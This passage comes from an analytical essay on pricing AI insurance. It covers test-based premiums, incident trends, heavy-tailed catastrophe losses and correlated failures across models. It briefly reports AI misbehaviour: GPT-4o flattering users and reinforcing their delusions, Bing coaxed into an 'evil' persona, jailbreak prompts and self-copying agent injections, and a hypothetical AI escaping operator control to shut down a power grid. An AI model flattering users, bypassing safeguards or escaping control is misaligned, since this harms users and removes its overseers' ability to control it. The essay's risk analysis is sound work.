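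Better questions would help, but AI is harder to inspect from outside than computer security. A cyber insurer can scan an applicant's website for weaknesses in minutes. In the report by Jia and colleagues, Tomo Asaka of the insurer Tokio Marine points out that AI systems are mostly inside individual companies, where outsiders can learn little about them.

### Nuclear premiums before there were accidents

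In the 1970s, American nuclear insurers had very few accidents to learn from. The insurers estimated, according to Trout and colleagues, that a serious incident would occur about once in every 400 years of a reactor's operation. A government report of the time put it at once in 20,000 years. A later study found that only the insurers' estimate was of the right order of magnitude. Trout and colleagues partly credit the insurers' engineers and their extensive plant inspections.

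This is a counterexample to the claim that estimates can come only from past losses, but it is less encouraging about how precise estimates made without them can be. If the true rate had been once in 150 years, the insurers would still have had roughly the right order of magnitude, but would have collected less than 40% of the premiums they needed. Estimates from two groups of experts also differed by a factor of 50, and a buyer had no reliable way to know at the time which group to believe.

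Nuclear insurers also had the advantage of time. A reactor runs for decades, so what an inspector learns about it stays useful for years. Trout and colleagues put the full cycle of development, use and learning at about 50 years for a nuclear plant and eight months for an AI agent. The shorter cycle for AI agents lets insurers learn faster, but they also have to inspect much more often.

### Using tests in place of claims

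The AI equivalent of a plant inspection is a technical test. At a panel reported by the Royal Gazette, Mr Scarratt, an executive at the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re, asked whether insurers should price AI risk from lawsuits or "actually plug into people's AI systems and stress-test them".

Trout and colleagues favour stress tests, and propose two main kinds. A performance evaluation runs a system through realistic tasks and counts how often it fails. In red teaming, testers deliberately try to break the system to see how much damage it could do. The results then go into a formula:

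premium = (severity × probability × exposure × system × sector × accumulation loading) ÷ (1 − profit margin)

Exposure is the amount of use. The system factor raises or lowers the price according to the safeguards in place, and the sector factor does so according to the kind of business. The accumulation loading is a surcharge for the chance that one cause will produce claims from many policyholders at once.

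Suppose a bank's customer service agent handles 200,000 conversations a year. The insurer simulates 10,000 conversations and finds seriously wrong advice in five of them, which implies 100 such errors a year. If one error in 50 leads to a claim and the average claim costs $15,000, the bank should expect two claims a year, costing $30,000 in total. The insurer multiplies this by 0.8 for good safeguards, 1.5 for the financial sector and 1.1 for accumulation, and gets $39,600. If profit is to be 10% of the premium, the premium is $44,000.

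This method improves on claims records because the estimate describes the bank's present system and the insurer can produce more data whenever it wants. Five failures are too few for a precise estimate, but 100,000 simulated conversations would produce about 50, and the insurer would not have to wait for real customers to be harmed.

The weakest number in the calculation is the assumption that one error in 50 leads to a claim, because the simulation did not measure this. If the true rate is one in ten, the premium should be $220,000. The bank's records of complaints about its human advisers might help estimate this rate, though customers may be quicker to sue over a machine's mistake, or slower to notice it.

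Tests are also poor at ruling out rare disasters. If 10,000 simulated conversations produce no failures of a particular kind, the insurer can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 3 in 10,000. At the bank's volume, that still allows up to 60 failures a year. Red teaming can find some rare failures faster because testers look for them deliberately, but it does not show how often those failures would happen in ordinary use.

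Benchmarks, the standard tests that developers use to compare models, mainly measure what a model can do, but Ed Pocock, global head of cyber security at Gallagher Re, told Global Reinsurance that insurers need to know how and how often models fail, and whether they could fail together. Developers also increasingly tailor their models to popular benchmarks, so a high score may reflect practice at the test. Testing each customer's system on the work it does would be better, but it can be expensive. Risk & Insurance's *Restricted AI Models and Opaque Benchmarks Threaten the Emerging AI Insurance Market* reports that a single run of one general set of tests on Claude Opus 4.6 cost just under $5,000. Four runs a year at that price would use almost half of the bank's $44,000 premium.

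Insurers cannot test some models at all. When Anthropic restricted its model Mythos to selected organisations in April 2026, Pocock asked what it would mean for reinsurers if the people they rely on to evaluate the most capable models could not access them. A customer that uses a model can let its insurer test the finished product, so restricted access matters less for an ordinary policy than for one covering harm from a model the customer does not use. For example, an insurer covering a hospital against hacking would like to know what someone misusing a restricted model could do to the hospital's network, but the insurer and the hospital may both lack access to the model.

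*Insurers cannot price what they cannot evaluate, Gallagher Re warns* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that insurers tend to charge for uncertainty when they cannot measure a risk. This brings back adverse selection. If an insurer knows only that a firm's expected loss is between $20,000 and $100,000, a cautious price will be near the top of that range, and a careful firm will refuse to pay it.

Comparing insured companies' test results with their later claims would show which tests predict losses. Trout and colleagues expect insurers to learn this from an early period of frequent, labour-intensive audits. Until they do, a price based on tests is better than a guess but falls short of what a mature market needs.

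### Are incidents becoming rarer?

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) has tried to measure whether AI is going wrong less often as people use it more. It built an index of incidents from sources including public incident databases, lawsuits and developers' safety disclosures. It also built an index of usage from figures such as daily messages, business spending on models and the amount of text models processed.

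From 2023 to 2025 the incident index roughly doubled each year, while the usage index grew to roughly 4.5 times its size each year. Over the two years, incidents grew about fourfold and usage about 20-fold, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80%. The decline remained when AIUC left out one or two of the sources.

The decline is probably real, but the 80% figure is uncertain. Trout and colleagues, who published the analysis, warn that the data are noisy and cover a short period, and that the indices combine very different events. A lawsuit over a suicide and a rude chatbot reply both count as incidents. Delays could also exaggerate the decline, because some 2025 incidents will reach the courts and databases only later, while usage figures are available almost immediately.

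Even a perfectly measured decline would describe only the frequency of incidents. If the average incident became five times as costly over the same two years, the expected loss per unit of use would not have fallen at all. Trout and colleagues themselves think the worst incidents are becoming more serious. An insurer that based premiums on revenue would also charge too little if a customer's use of AI grew twentyfold and its revenue did not. Trout and colleagues therefore recommend charging by usage, much as some motor insurers charge by the mile.

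AIUC has a commercial interest in these findings because it sells audit-based AI insurance. It led the report by Trout and colleagues, which also contains the case for pricing from tests. The report's many co-authors include researchers from Stanford, Anthropic and OpenAI, but they do not necessarily endorse every claim. To its credit, the report also includes much that might put off a buyer or an investor, such as evidence of rising severity.

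### Why insurers do not pool what they know

Sharing data would solve much of the small-numbers problem. If ten insurers each have 1,000 customers and ten claims a year, together they collect 100 claims in one year, which would take a single insurer ten years. The typical error in their estimate of the claim rate falls from about 32% to 10%, and the data are still recent enough to use.

Each insurer nevertheless has a reason to keep its claims data private. If nine of ten insurers share their data and the tenth can read the results, the tenth sees 90 claims as well as its own ten, without helping its rivals. The insurer with the most claims has the least to gain from sharing, because its private record lets it pick good customers that others overcharge. In the United States, the McCarran-Ferguson Act already allows insurers to pool claims data, so Trout and colleagues blame competition rather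 than antitrust law for the lack of sharing.

A database can exclude freeloaders by admitting only contributors. Several large cyber insurers did something similar in 2021, more than 20 years after the first cyber policies, when they formed CyberAcuView to analyse their combined data. Trout and colleagues argue that AI insurers should pool data sooner because private data lose their value within months, and because a record of how often a model makes things up is of little use to attackers. The first reason is only partly convincing, since shared data go out of date just as quickly. Pooling is still worthwhile because it gathers enough claims to be useful before that happens.

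One proposal is for insurers and reinsurers to build a shared database of AI claims and public reports. Each entry would describe the system, its underlying model, the kind of harm, the estimated loss and, if known, the cause. The loss estimates would be especially valuable because public incident databases rarely include exact costs. Insurers would first have to identify the AI claims in their own files, where they are now mixed in with ordinary professional and cyber claims.

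Claims files would still leave out near misses, which companies have little reason to reveal. Insurers have sometimes even helped policyholders hide damaging information to protect them from lawsuits. Trout and colleagues therefore want the US standards agency NIST to consider running a voluntary, anonymous database, modelled on NASA's aviation database. They also want governments to make companies disclose severe incidents. The European Union's AI Act requires some reports of this kind, but much of the information will go only to the authorities. An American plan for an AI information-sharing centre appeared to have stalled by July 2026, and it would have focused on critical infrastructure, a small part of what most insurers cover.

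To work out how often incidents happen, insurers would need to know how much people use each kind of system, even if they had a complete list of incidents. Fifty wrongly deleted databases would be much less worrying among ten million coding agents than among 1,000. Developers already have much of this information, because they charge business customers by usage.

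## Losses with no known upper bound

Shared claims records would help insurers price frequent AI losses much more than the worst ones, which may happen once in a generation or never. People who call AI uninsurable often have these worst losses in mind. Describing them as "unbounded" conflates three different problems.

A loss can be very large but have a known limit. The insurer of a building worth $2 billion, for example, knows the most it could have to pay, and can split the policy with other insurers until no share could ruin any of them. A type of loss can also be heavy-tailed, meaning extreme cases are common enough to have a big effect on the average. Sometimes nobody can state the probability of a loss, even if everyone agrees how large it would be.

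### Paying for not knowing the odds

Suppose an AI disaster would cost exactly $100 billion. The annual pure premium (the expected loss, with nothing added for expenses or capital) is $10 million if the chance of the disaster is 1 in 10,000 a year, and $1 billion if it is 1 in 100.

An insurer that trusts two experts equally, one for each figure, would average the figures and get a price of about $505 million. This price depends far more on the weight the insurer gives to the pessimist than on the optimist's estimate. Lowering the optimist's estimate to one in a million would reduce the price only to about $500 million, while cutting the pessimist's weight from 50% to 10% would reduce it to $109 million.

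Economists call this kind of uncertainty about a probability "ambiguity", and insurers charge for it. Kunreuther, Hogarth and Meszaros (1993), in *Insurer Ambiguity and Market Failure*, reported surveys of people who set premiums. In one, actuaries priced a warranty on 100,000 computers with a part that would cost $100 to repair. There was a 1% chance that the part would fail in every computer and a 99% chance that it would fail in none, so the expected loss was $100,000. The median premium was about $122,000 when the 1% was well established and about $1.1 million when it was ambiguous. The higher premium would equal the expected loss only if the chance of failure were 11%.

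At most 22 actuaries priced each version, so the ninefold increase is a rough figure. A separate survey of underwriters found a smaller effect. The underwriters priced cover for an underground chemical tank with a 1% chance of a leak costing $1 million, an expected loss of $10,000.

| What the underwriters knew about the tank | Average premium |
|---|---|
| Experts agree on the probability and the cost | $17,500 |
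| Experts agree on the probability, but the cost could be anything from zero to $2 million | $24,400 |
| Experts disagree about the probability but agree on the cost | $27,000 |
| Both are uncertain | $32,300 |

Only 19% of the underwriters' questionnaires came back, but the same pattern appeared for both an earthquake and an unnamed risk. The study suggests several reasons. Insolvency can wreck managers' careers, and they can't spread that risk across many companies as shareholders can. An underwriter may also add a margin for uncertainty without knowing that the actuary has already added one.

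Part of the surcharge may reflect a higher average probability of loss rather than a dislike of ambiguity. Cabantous, Hilton and colleagues (2011), in *Is Imprecise Knowledge Better than Conflicting Expertise?*, asked American insurers to price flood, hurricane and fire cover for 1,000 homes. In some versions, two modelling firms agreed on a 1% chance of damage. In others, they agreed only on a range of 0.5% to 2%, or one firm said 0.5% and the other 2%. On average, the insurers charged 25% to 30% more when the probability was ambiguous. But the average of 0.5% and 2% is 1.25%, so an insurer with no dislike of ambiguity would also have charged 25% more.

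They also found that insurers charged 13.9% more for hurricanes when the firms contradicted each other than when the firms gave the same vague range, and 8.5% more for floods. But insurers charged 8.3% less for house fires, which they know well. Averaging does not explain this pattern. AI catastrophes are more like hurricanes than house fires, since experts disagree about them and there is little history to settle the disagreement.

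Some insurers will not offer a price at all. Kunreuther and colleagues contacted reinsurers, but only 9% returned usable answers, so the researchers also interviewed some. The interviewees would probably cover an unfamiliar risk, or one on which experts disagreed, at a higher price. But they tended to refuse at any price if "there is something you don't know that could make a difference". An underwriter considering a policy for an AI developer has good reason to suspect that they lack such information, because the developer has tested models that nobody outside the company has seen.

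### When the average depends on the worst case

The standard model of a heavy tail is the Pareto distribution. If every loss is at least $1 million, it gives

chance that a loss exceeds x = ($1 million ÷ x)^α

where α, the tail exponent, sets how quickly large losses become rare. At an exponent of 2, a loss ten times as large is 100 times less likely. At an exponent of 1, it is only ten times less likely. The average loss is $1 million × α ÷ (α − 1) if α is above 1, and infinite otherwise.

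| Tail exponent | Chance that a loss exceeds $1 billion | Average loss | Average payment under a $50 million limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 1,000,000 | $2 million | $1.98 million |
| 1.1 | About 1 in 2,000 | $11 million | $4.2 million |
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 | Infinite | $4.9 million |

Real losses are finite, because there is a limited amount in the world to destroy. In practice, an infinite average means that the average loss in an insurer's records tends to keep rising as the records get longer, and that any estimate of the average depends on the maximum loss the analyst assumes. At an exponent of 0.8, for example, the average loss is about $75 million if no loss can exceed $1 trillion, and about $195 million if the maximum is $100 trillion.

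A policy limit removes this difficulty for the insurer. At an exponent of 1, the insurer always pays the first $1 million. It pays each further dollar only if the loss is that large, and the chance of that is inversely proportional to the size of the loss. With a $50 million limit, adding up those chances gives an average payment of $1 million × (1 + ln 50), or about $4.9 million, where ln is the natural logarithm. Doubling the limit to $100 million adds only about $0.7 million to the average payment, though the insurer would also need capital for a possible $100 million claim.

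The limit also greatly reduces the effect of errors in estimating the tail. Suppose an insurer has records of 100 losses and estimates an exponent of 1.1. The typical error is about 0.11, so the true exponent could easily be 1.2, which gives an average loss of $6 million, or 1, which gives an infinite average. Under a $50 million limit, an insurer that assumed 1.1 when the true exponent was 1 would charge only about 14% too little. Insurers therefore don't need to know how bad the worst case is to offer today's AI policies, which have limits of $50 million or less.

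But the policyholder bears any loss above the limit, or the victims do if the policyholder cannot pay. At an exponent of 1.1, the average loss is $11 million and the $50 million policy pays an average of $4.2 million, which leaves more than 60% of the expected loss uninsured.

### When pooling makes things worse

Pooling normally makes insurers safer, but a heavy enough tail can reverse this. Suppose ten insurers each face one independent loss from the Pareto distribution above, and each fails if it has to pay more than $100 million. If they share all ten losses equally, they all fail when the total exceeds $1 billion, which a single huge loss can cause.

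| Tail exponent | Chance that an insurer fails alone | Chance that it fails in the pool |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | About 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 | 1% | About 1% |
| 0.5 | 10% | At least 27% |

At an exponent of 2, the pool cuts each insurer's chance of failure to about a tenth. At 0.5, the chance of failure nearly triples, because losses above $1 billion are so common that each member loses more by sharing the other nine's losses than it gains by sharing its own. *Value-at-Risk Diversification of α-stable Risks* (2017) credits this result to the economists Ibragimov, Jaffee and Walden, who found that distributions with an infinite average could describe some earthquake losses. For risks like these, pooling sharply raises the chance of failure even if the losses are independent.

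Pooling can also fail when losses have a ceiling. *Nondiversification traps in catastrophe insurance markets* (Ibragimov, Jaffee and Walden) describes how insurers may choose not to cover a risk even when the market has enough capacity to share it fully. This can happen when the distribution of losses has heavy tails and insurers have limited liability, meaning that their owners can lose no more than they invested.

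As a simplified example, suppose 1,000 insurers have $150 million of capital each, and each covers a different disaster with a 0.1% yearly chance of costing $10 billion. An insurer on its own fails about once in 1,000 years. In a pool of ten, any of the ten disasters would cost each member $1 billion, so all ten fail about once in 100 years. In a pool of all 1,000, each disaster costs each member $10 million, so it would take 16 in one year to ruin them. Every insurer would be far safer in the large pool, but none wants to be among the first ten to join. Ibragimov and colleagues see a possible role for a central agency in coordinating insurers.

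So pooling does harm only if individual losses are too large for the number of members and their capital. Real catastrophe pools can avoid this by limiting what they cover. *Asymptotic Analysis of Optimal Diversification in Catastrophe Risk Pooling* (2025) names funds for Florida hurricanes and for disasters in the Caribbean and Africa, and models a pool that covers only a defined layer of each member's loss. It assumes that members' losses are independent, which is doubtful for AI insurance policies that depend on the same few AI models.

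A pool made up only of AI developers would be much more like the ten insurers than the 1,000. A global reinsurer is better placed because it can hold AI catastrophe risk alongside earthquakes and hurricanes, which have quite different causes. This works only if the AI portion stays small compared with the rest of its business, which is a good reason for low limits even if the price is right.

### Whether the worst AI losses are growing

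Trout and colleagues see "signs of thickening tails" in the record of AI incidents, meaning that extreme losses may be becoming more likely. Their examples range from a refund that Air Canada's chatbot invented in 2022 to Wolf River's 2025 lawsuit against Google over contracts allegedly worth tens of millions of dollars. A growing number of lawsuits now blame chatbots for deaths, and they think each could settle for millions or tens of millions.

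These cases are good evidence that AI can now cause losses much larger than a C$812 refund, but weaker evidence that the shape of the loss distribution has changed. The researchers picked a few prominent cases rather than fitting a curve to a full set of losses, and some of the amounts are claims or forecasts. The largest loss also tends to grow as incidents become more common, even if the distribution keeps the same shape. If the number of incidents quadruples, as AIUC's index did between 2023 and 2025, the largest loss will typically double if the tail exponent is 2 and quadruple if it is 1.

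They also cite Anthropic's Mythos models, which found unknown security flaws in every major operating system and browser. Mozilla used Mythos to help fix 423 security bugs in Firefox in April 2026, compared with 258 in all of 2025. An attacker with the same ability could do enormous damage, but these figures measure bugs fixed, not losses. How such models change the risk of extreme losses depends on whether defenders or attackers get to use them first.

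Many experts also warn that AI could help terrorists make biological weapons, and some warn that people could lose control of advanced systems. These warnings are a serious reason to plan for a catastrophe without waiting for one to confirm them. But an insurer cannot estimate a loss distribution, or its tail exponent, from the statement that something could happen. Even if a panel agreed on a 1% chance, it would still have to estimate how much the event would cost.

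Trout and colleagues write that AI agent losses could become heavy-tailed if people make little effort to control the extremes. They do not claim that the losses already are. For now, an insurer has good reason to treat a heavy tail as a real possibility, but no basis for choosing between a tail exponent of 2 and one of 1.

### Where private insurance might stop

Trout and colleagues expect private insurers to offer limited cover for AI catastrophes costing less than about $50 billion, and almost none for larger ones. Their examples of events below that threshold include the CrowdStrike software failure of 2024, which they say cost the United States tens of billions of dollars. Their examples above it include the attacks of 11 September 2001, at about $150 billion, and the COVID-19 pandemic, at about $20 trillion.

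The $50 billion figure is better read as a rough guide to how much insurers will agree to cover in advance than as the most they could pay. They paid more than that, in today's money, for the 2001 attacks, but they had not charged for the risk.

Insured losses may also be much smaller than economic losses. Trout and colleagues attribute about $42 billion of the $150 billion to property, $14 billion to lives, and most of the rest to people and businesses changing their behaviour out of fear. Insurance seldom pays for such changes in behaviour. An AI disaster that cost the economy $100 billion might therefore produce insured losses well below $50 billion, which private insurers might be able to cover.

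The line can also move as insurers gain capital and learn more about a risk. In 1993, when a major Californian earthquake might have caused $45 billion of property damage, Kunreuther and colleagues suggested that the government might take over losses above $10 billion. That is more than $20 billion in today's money, still well below $50 billion. Insurers then knew far more about earthquakes than they now know about AI catastrophes.

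A law could create an upper bound by capping what a developer owes. Trout argued in 2024 that premiums would be prohibitive without a cap. He thought raising the cap far beyond a level such as $200 billion would probably make developers build less rather than take more care. A $200 billion cap is four times the $50 billion line, so a developer would need other sources of money to meet it, possibly public ones. Victims would bear any loss above the cap.

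No amount of capital would make human extinction insurable. Insurance moves money from people who have not suffered a loss to people who have, and after extinction there would be no one in either group. The same is true of a government guarantee, as Trout (2024) acknowledges in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*. Insurers could still cover smaller disasters with similar causes, such as an AI system that escapes its operators' control and shuts down a power grid for a week. A policy for such an event could have an ordinary trigger and limit.

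### Estimating disasters that have not happened

Insurers can estimate the cost of a catastrophe before one happens. Every year the US Treasury describes a hypothetical terrorist attack and asks insurers how much it would cost them. Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026) propose a similar exercise for AI, and Trout and colleagues want the Treasury to add AI scenarios to its terrorism insurance programme.

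In the 2026 exercise, terrorists crash a hijacked cargo plane full of fuel into data centres in Virginia and attack a large cloud provider with malware at about the same time. The Treasury gives insurers the coordinates of the crash and the types of building affected, and tells them to assume that cloud service returns within a week. Insurers then estimate their losses, including property damage and disability claims, and calculate how much would fall within their deductibles and how much the government would owe. The Treasury receives only combined, anonymous results.

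Since 2017 all but the smallest insurers in the programme have had to take part, and at least 90% respond. By one estimate, the exercise involved more than 700 companies that year, while 57 firms took part in a comparable exercise at Lloyd's in 2023. Carpenter and colleagues estimate that the terrorism programme costs $4 million to $7 million a year.

Scenario results can be very useful even when no one knows how likely the event is. In one scenario, an attack on nuclear power plants caused more than $240 billion of losses. The federal terrorism programme stops at $100 billion a year, so even if all the damage were insured, at least $140 billion would be beyond what anyone was obliged to pay. An insurer can also use a scenario to find policies that would pay unexpectedly, or to lower its limits until it could survive the event.

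An AI version would start with much poorer information. An insurer knows which buildings it covers in Virginia, but often not which of its customers use Claude or GPT. Its first estimate of the damage from a faulty model would therefore be mostly guesswork. That could be a good reason to run the exercise, since insurers would have to start asking customers which models they use. But if hundreds of insurers produced similar totals, that might only be because they started from the same assumptions.

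Carpenter and colleagues admit that AI catastrophes could be much harder to describe than a plane crash, because they might be global and one might set off others. But they argue that a biological attack or a large cyber attack does much the same damage whether or not AI helped to cause it, so insurers can reuse their existing work. This argument is strong for those two cases but weaker for a loss of control over an AI system, which has no close equivalent among the disasters insurers have studied.

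They also point to the growth of private terrorism insurance as a sign that the approach works. The exercise may have helped, but the government was giving insurers free protection against extreme losses throughout, which is at least as likely to explain the growth.

The larger difficulty is that a scenario gives the cost of an event but not its probability. Even if insurers knew that an AI disaster would cost $100 billion, the pure premium could be $10 million or $1 billion, depending on whether the probability was 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100.

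The missing probability would have to come from expert judgement. Trout proposes regular surveys of independent experts and AI developers, using a method called the Bayesian Truth Serum. Each expert gives an estimate and predicts what the others will say, and experts earn more for answers that are more common than the group predicted. In theory, each expert does best by answering honestly, as long as they expect most of the others to be honest. Trout would use the results to set fees that developers must pay. This would give developers a reason to submit low estimates, so he wants most of the experts to be independent.

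Honest estimates can still be wrong, and experts have little chance to learn from their mistakes when disasters are rare. The two nuclear accident estimates from the 1970s differed by a factor of 50. An insurer could survive an error that large on a policy with a $50 million limit, because it could lose no more than that on a claim. If it had promised to pay $100 billion, the same error could leave it with a fiftieth of the premiums it needed, and it would have no way of finding out until the disaster happened.

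## One model failure, many claims at once

A $50 million policy limit caps what an insurer pays on one claim, but 200 claims at that limit from a single cause would still cost it $10 billion. Insurers call this accumulation risk, and general-purpose AI is especially prone to it because so many businesses depend on the same few models.

### What a little correlation costs

Take the earlier pool of 10,000 firms, each with a 1% chance a year of losing $1 million. The pool was cheap to insure because the losses were independent. If they are not, the variance of the number of losses (the square of the standard deviation) is

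variance = np(1 − p)[1 + (n − 1)ρ]

where n is the number of firms, p is each firm's chance of a loss, and ρ (rho) is the correlation between any two firms' losses. A ρ of 0 means the losses are unrelated, and a ρ of 1 means that all the firms have losses in the same years.

| Correlation (ρ) | A firm's chance of a loss if another given firm has one | Standard deviation of the pool's yearly losses | Yearly cost of capital per firm |
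|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | $10 million | $240 |
| 0.01 | About 2% | $100 million | $2,400 |
| 0.05 | About 6% | $223 million | $5,300 |

The last column uses the same rule as before, with capital of three standard deviations at 8% a year. Even a correlation of 0.01 makes 10,000 firms no better at spreading risk than 100 independent ones. Adding more firms would hardly help, because in a very large pool the equivalent number of independent firms is about 1/ρ, which is 100 at a correlation of 0.01 and only 20 at 0.05.

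Now suppose all 10,000 firms use the same model, and their only losses come from a failure that happens about once in 100 years and costs each of them $1 million. Each firm still has a 1% chance of a loss each year, and the expected total loss is still $100 million a year. But the insurer pays nothing in most years and $10 billion in a year when the failure happens.

To be sure of paying, the insurer needs $10 billion available every year. Premiums provide some of it, and investors provide the rest at 8%. Leaving out expenses, the total premium P, in millions of dollars, is

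P = 100 + 0.08 × (10,000 − P)

which gives about $833 million, or $83,300 per firm. With independent losses, each firm would pay $10,240. Pooling now achieves almost nothing, because a firm that kept its own $1 million in reserve would pay $80,000 a year for the capital and expect to lose another $10,000.

Even with an accurate ρ, an insurer cannot tell how bad its worst year could be. In one hypothetical pool, no firm has a loss in half of all years, and each firm has a 2% chance of one in the other half. Its worst years cost a little over $200 million. In a second pool, losses are independent except for a 1-in-10,000-year event that hits every firm and costs $10 billion. Both pools have a correlation of about 0.01 and a standard deviation of about $100 million. Capital of $300 million would easily cover the first pool's worst years but would fall far short of the $10 billion loss in the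 second.

### How many suppliers there are

The most careful public estimate of market shares comes from Tully, Redfern and colleagues (2025), in *2025: The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise*, a report by the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures. They surveyed roughly 500 American business decision-makers about which models their companies used, weighted the answers by company size, and checked the results against published financial figures. They estimated that Anthropic received 40% of business spending on access to language models, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%, or 88% together.

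Menlo has invested in Anthropic. *Leaders, Gainers and Unexpected Winners in the Enterprise AI Arms Race*, a survey by the rival investor a16z, put OpenAI's share of spending at about 56%. The two firms disagree about which company leads, but both report that the same three companies dominate the market. Spending is only a rough guide to insured losses, since a cheap model that approves loans could cause far more damage than an expensive one that writes code.

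Having three providers is still much better than having one. If the pool's firms were divided among the providers in Menlo's proportions, and each provider had a 1% chance a year of a failure that cost each of its customers $1 million, the largest single failure would cost $4 billion instead of $10 billion. An insurer with enough money to cover that failure would charge the pool about $389 million, less than half of the $833 million. If the providers' failures were unrelated, two would fail in the same year only about once in 3,400 years.

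Trout and colleagues point out that most companies building AI applications keep a second provider's model as a backup. This protects well against outages, which are easy to notice, but much less against wrong answers, because companies don't switch away from a model that seems to be working.

### Causes that many firms share

The simplest shared cause is a bad update. In 2025 OpenAI changed its model GPT-4o to be more agreeable, then reversed the change a week later because the model had begun to flatter users and reinforce their delusions. Every business using that version got the new behaviour at about the same time, without having done anything wrong. A provider can also change many customers' risks at once by retiring a model they rely on.

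Some faults lie between the model and the customer. Security researchers found a flaw that affected all agents built with Salesforce's Agentforce and could have exposed customers' sensitive data. Amazon, Microsoft and Google together provide about 60% of the computing, storage and networking on which AI agents run, so a cloud failure could also stop agents that use different models.

An attack can cross from one provider's models to another's. Researchers have demonstrated prompts that reliably defeat models' safeguards, and hidden instructions that copy themselves from agent to agent. Trout and colleagues report that such attacks had not yet caused a major loss, and they attribute this to the industry rebuilding its software every few months. Attackers have less time to exploit a weakness if the next version removes it.

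A court can create thousands of claims without any technical fault. If an appeal court made businesses liable for a kind of chatbot error that had previously cost them nothing, many firms that had made it could face claims at once. Spreading policies across several model providers would not reduce this risk. Trout and colleagues note that unexpected changes in liability law helped bring American liability insurance close to collapse in the 1980s.

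The least understood cause is agents affecting one another. In early 2023, people coaxed Microsoft's Bing chatbot into playing an "evil" character and posted the results online. The chatbot then found those posts when it searched the web, which made the character easier to bring out again. Nobody lost much money, but purchasing agents at many companies could react to one another's orders in a similar loop, as trading algorithms have done in sudden stock market crashes. Trout and colleagues expect no more than fifty people in the world study such failures full-time.

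### Whether different models make the same mistakes

The saving from having three providers depends on their models failing at different times. Researchers have not directly measured whether they do, but they have repeatedly tested whether different models get the same questions wrong.

In one recent test, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra made mostly the same mistakes. *FinGREAT* (Mehra, Routledge and colleagues, 2026) had models match 483 passages from American company reports to the accounting relationships they described. At least one of the two models got 43 passages wrong, and both got 27 of those wrong. That is about 35 errors each, so independent errors would have overlapped on only two or three passages. Some passages may have been ambiguous, since the three human reviewers did not always agree either.

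Models also tend to choose the same wrong answer. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options, and found that models that erred on a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared GPT-4.1 and two Claude models. Any two of them gave the same answer on about 70% of the questions both got wrong, compared with 31% to 38% expected by chance, though each pair had only 14 or 15 such questions. The models were generally confident in these shared errors, so a warning based on low confidence would have missed many of them.

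The risk of many claims at once may grow as models improve. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied more than 350 models and found that more accurate models made more similar errors, even when different companies had built them.

However, the results vary greatly with the task. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) found a correlation of only 0.12 between Claude's and Gemini's errors on 62 tasks. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found a correlation of 0.74 between the errors of older models from the same two families on 568 forecasting questions. Human forecasters' errors typically have a correlation of 0.1 to 0.3. The 0.12 result shows that two leading models can fail quite differently, but it comes from a small test, and most other evidence suggests that models fail in similar ways.

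Choosing models from different families helps less than one might hope. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, asked how often two models would both accept the same false claim. If each model accepts a share p of false claims, then

chance that both accept = p² + ρp(1 − p)

Researchers tested 15 models whose weights are public. When they read the models' judgements from their internal activity, the error correlation averaged 0.36 for pairs from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families. If two models each accept 10% of false claims, both would accept the same false claim 4.2% of the time at the first correlation and 3.3% at the second, compared with 1% if their errors were independent. In the actual tests, mixing families reduced shared errors from 9.8% to 8.9% with one method of reading the models and slightly increased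 them with another. A firm that uses one company's model to check another's may therefore be less safe than it thinks.

Large groups of models fail together more often than comparisons of pairs suggest. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 mathematics problems. All 67 failed on 17 of the problems (5.2%), while a standard statistical model based on the correlations between pairs predicted only 2.3%. Chen also proved that pairwise correlations cannot determine how often every model fails, the same difficulty as with the two insurance pools that shared a ρ of 0.01. Seventeen problems are too few for a precise estimate, but an insurer that relied on pairwise correlations alone could badly underestimate the losses in its worst year.

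An insurer cannot use these correlations in the formula for its pool, because they describe errors across questions and the formula requires losses across firms in the same year. If every model always misread the same rare tax form, and firms came across it at random times, the error would raise the average number of claims without making the claims arrive together. Shared errors become an accumulation problem when something triggers them at many firms at once, such as a new tax rule that every model misreads in the same filing season. The studies are therefore good evidence that using several providers gives only partial protection, but they don't show how much.

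### The CrowdStrike outage

The closest large example so far involved security software, not a language model. On 19 July 2024 a faulty update from CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's count. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed appointments. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but staff still had to repair many of the machines by hand.

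Parametrix, a company that models and insures cloud outages, estimated that the Fortune 500 companies other than Microsoft lost $5.4 billion. It expected insurance to pay 10% to 20% of that, or $540 million to $1.08 billion. CyberCube, which models cyber risk for insurers, put the cost to cyber insurers worldwide at $400 million to $1.5 billion. Both were early estimates. Trout and colleagues' figure for the United States, tens of billions of dollars, is much higher than Parametrix's, partly because Parametrix left out smaller companies.

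This event was manageable for insurers, since even CyberCube's upper figure is only about a tenth of a year's worldwide cyber premiums. That is partly because policyholders bore most of the loss themselves. Many had large deductibles or low limits, and cyber policies often start paying for lost business only after a waiting period of several hours.

A provider could undo a bad model update more easily than CrowdStrike could undo its faulty one, because the model usually runs on the provider's own servers rather than on millions of customers' computers. But a crashed computer is obvious within seconds, while a model that misreads income statements can go on approving bad loans for months. An AI failure could therefore cost more even if it is quicker to fix.

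### Why hurricanes are easier to reinsure

Hurricanes also produce thousands of claims at once, but reinsurers routinely cover them, partly because each hurricane hits one region. Suppose a reinsurer has promised up to $200 million to each of 20 insurers around the world. A hurricane in Florida might lead three of them to claim the full amount, and the reinsurer could pay the $600 million with premiums from the other 17. If customers of all 20 insurers used the same AI model, a fault in it could cost the reinsurer $4 billion.

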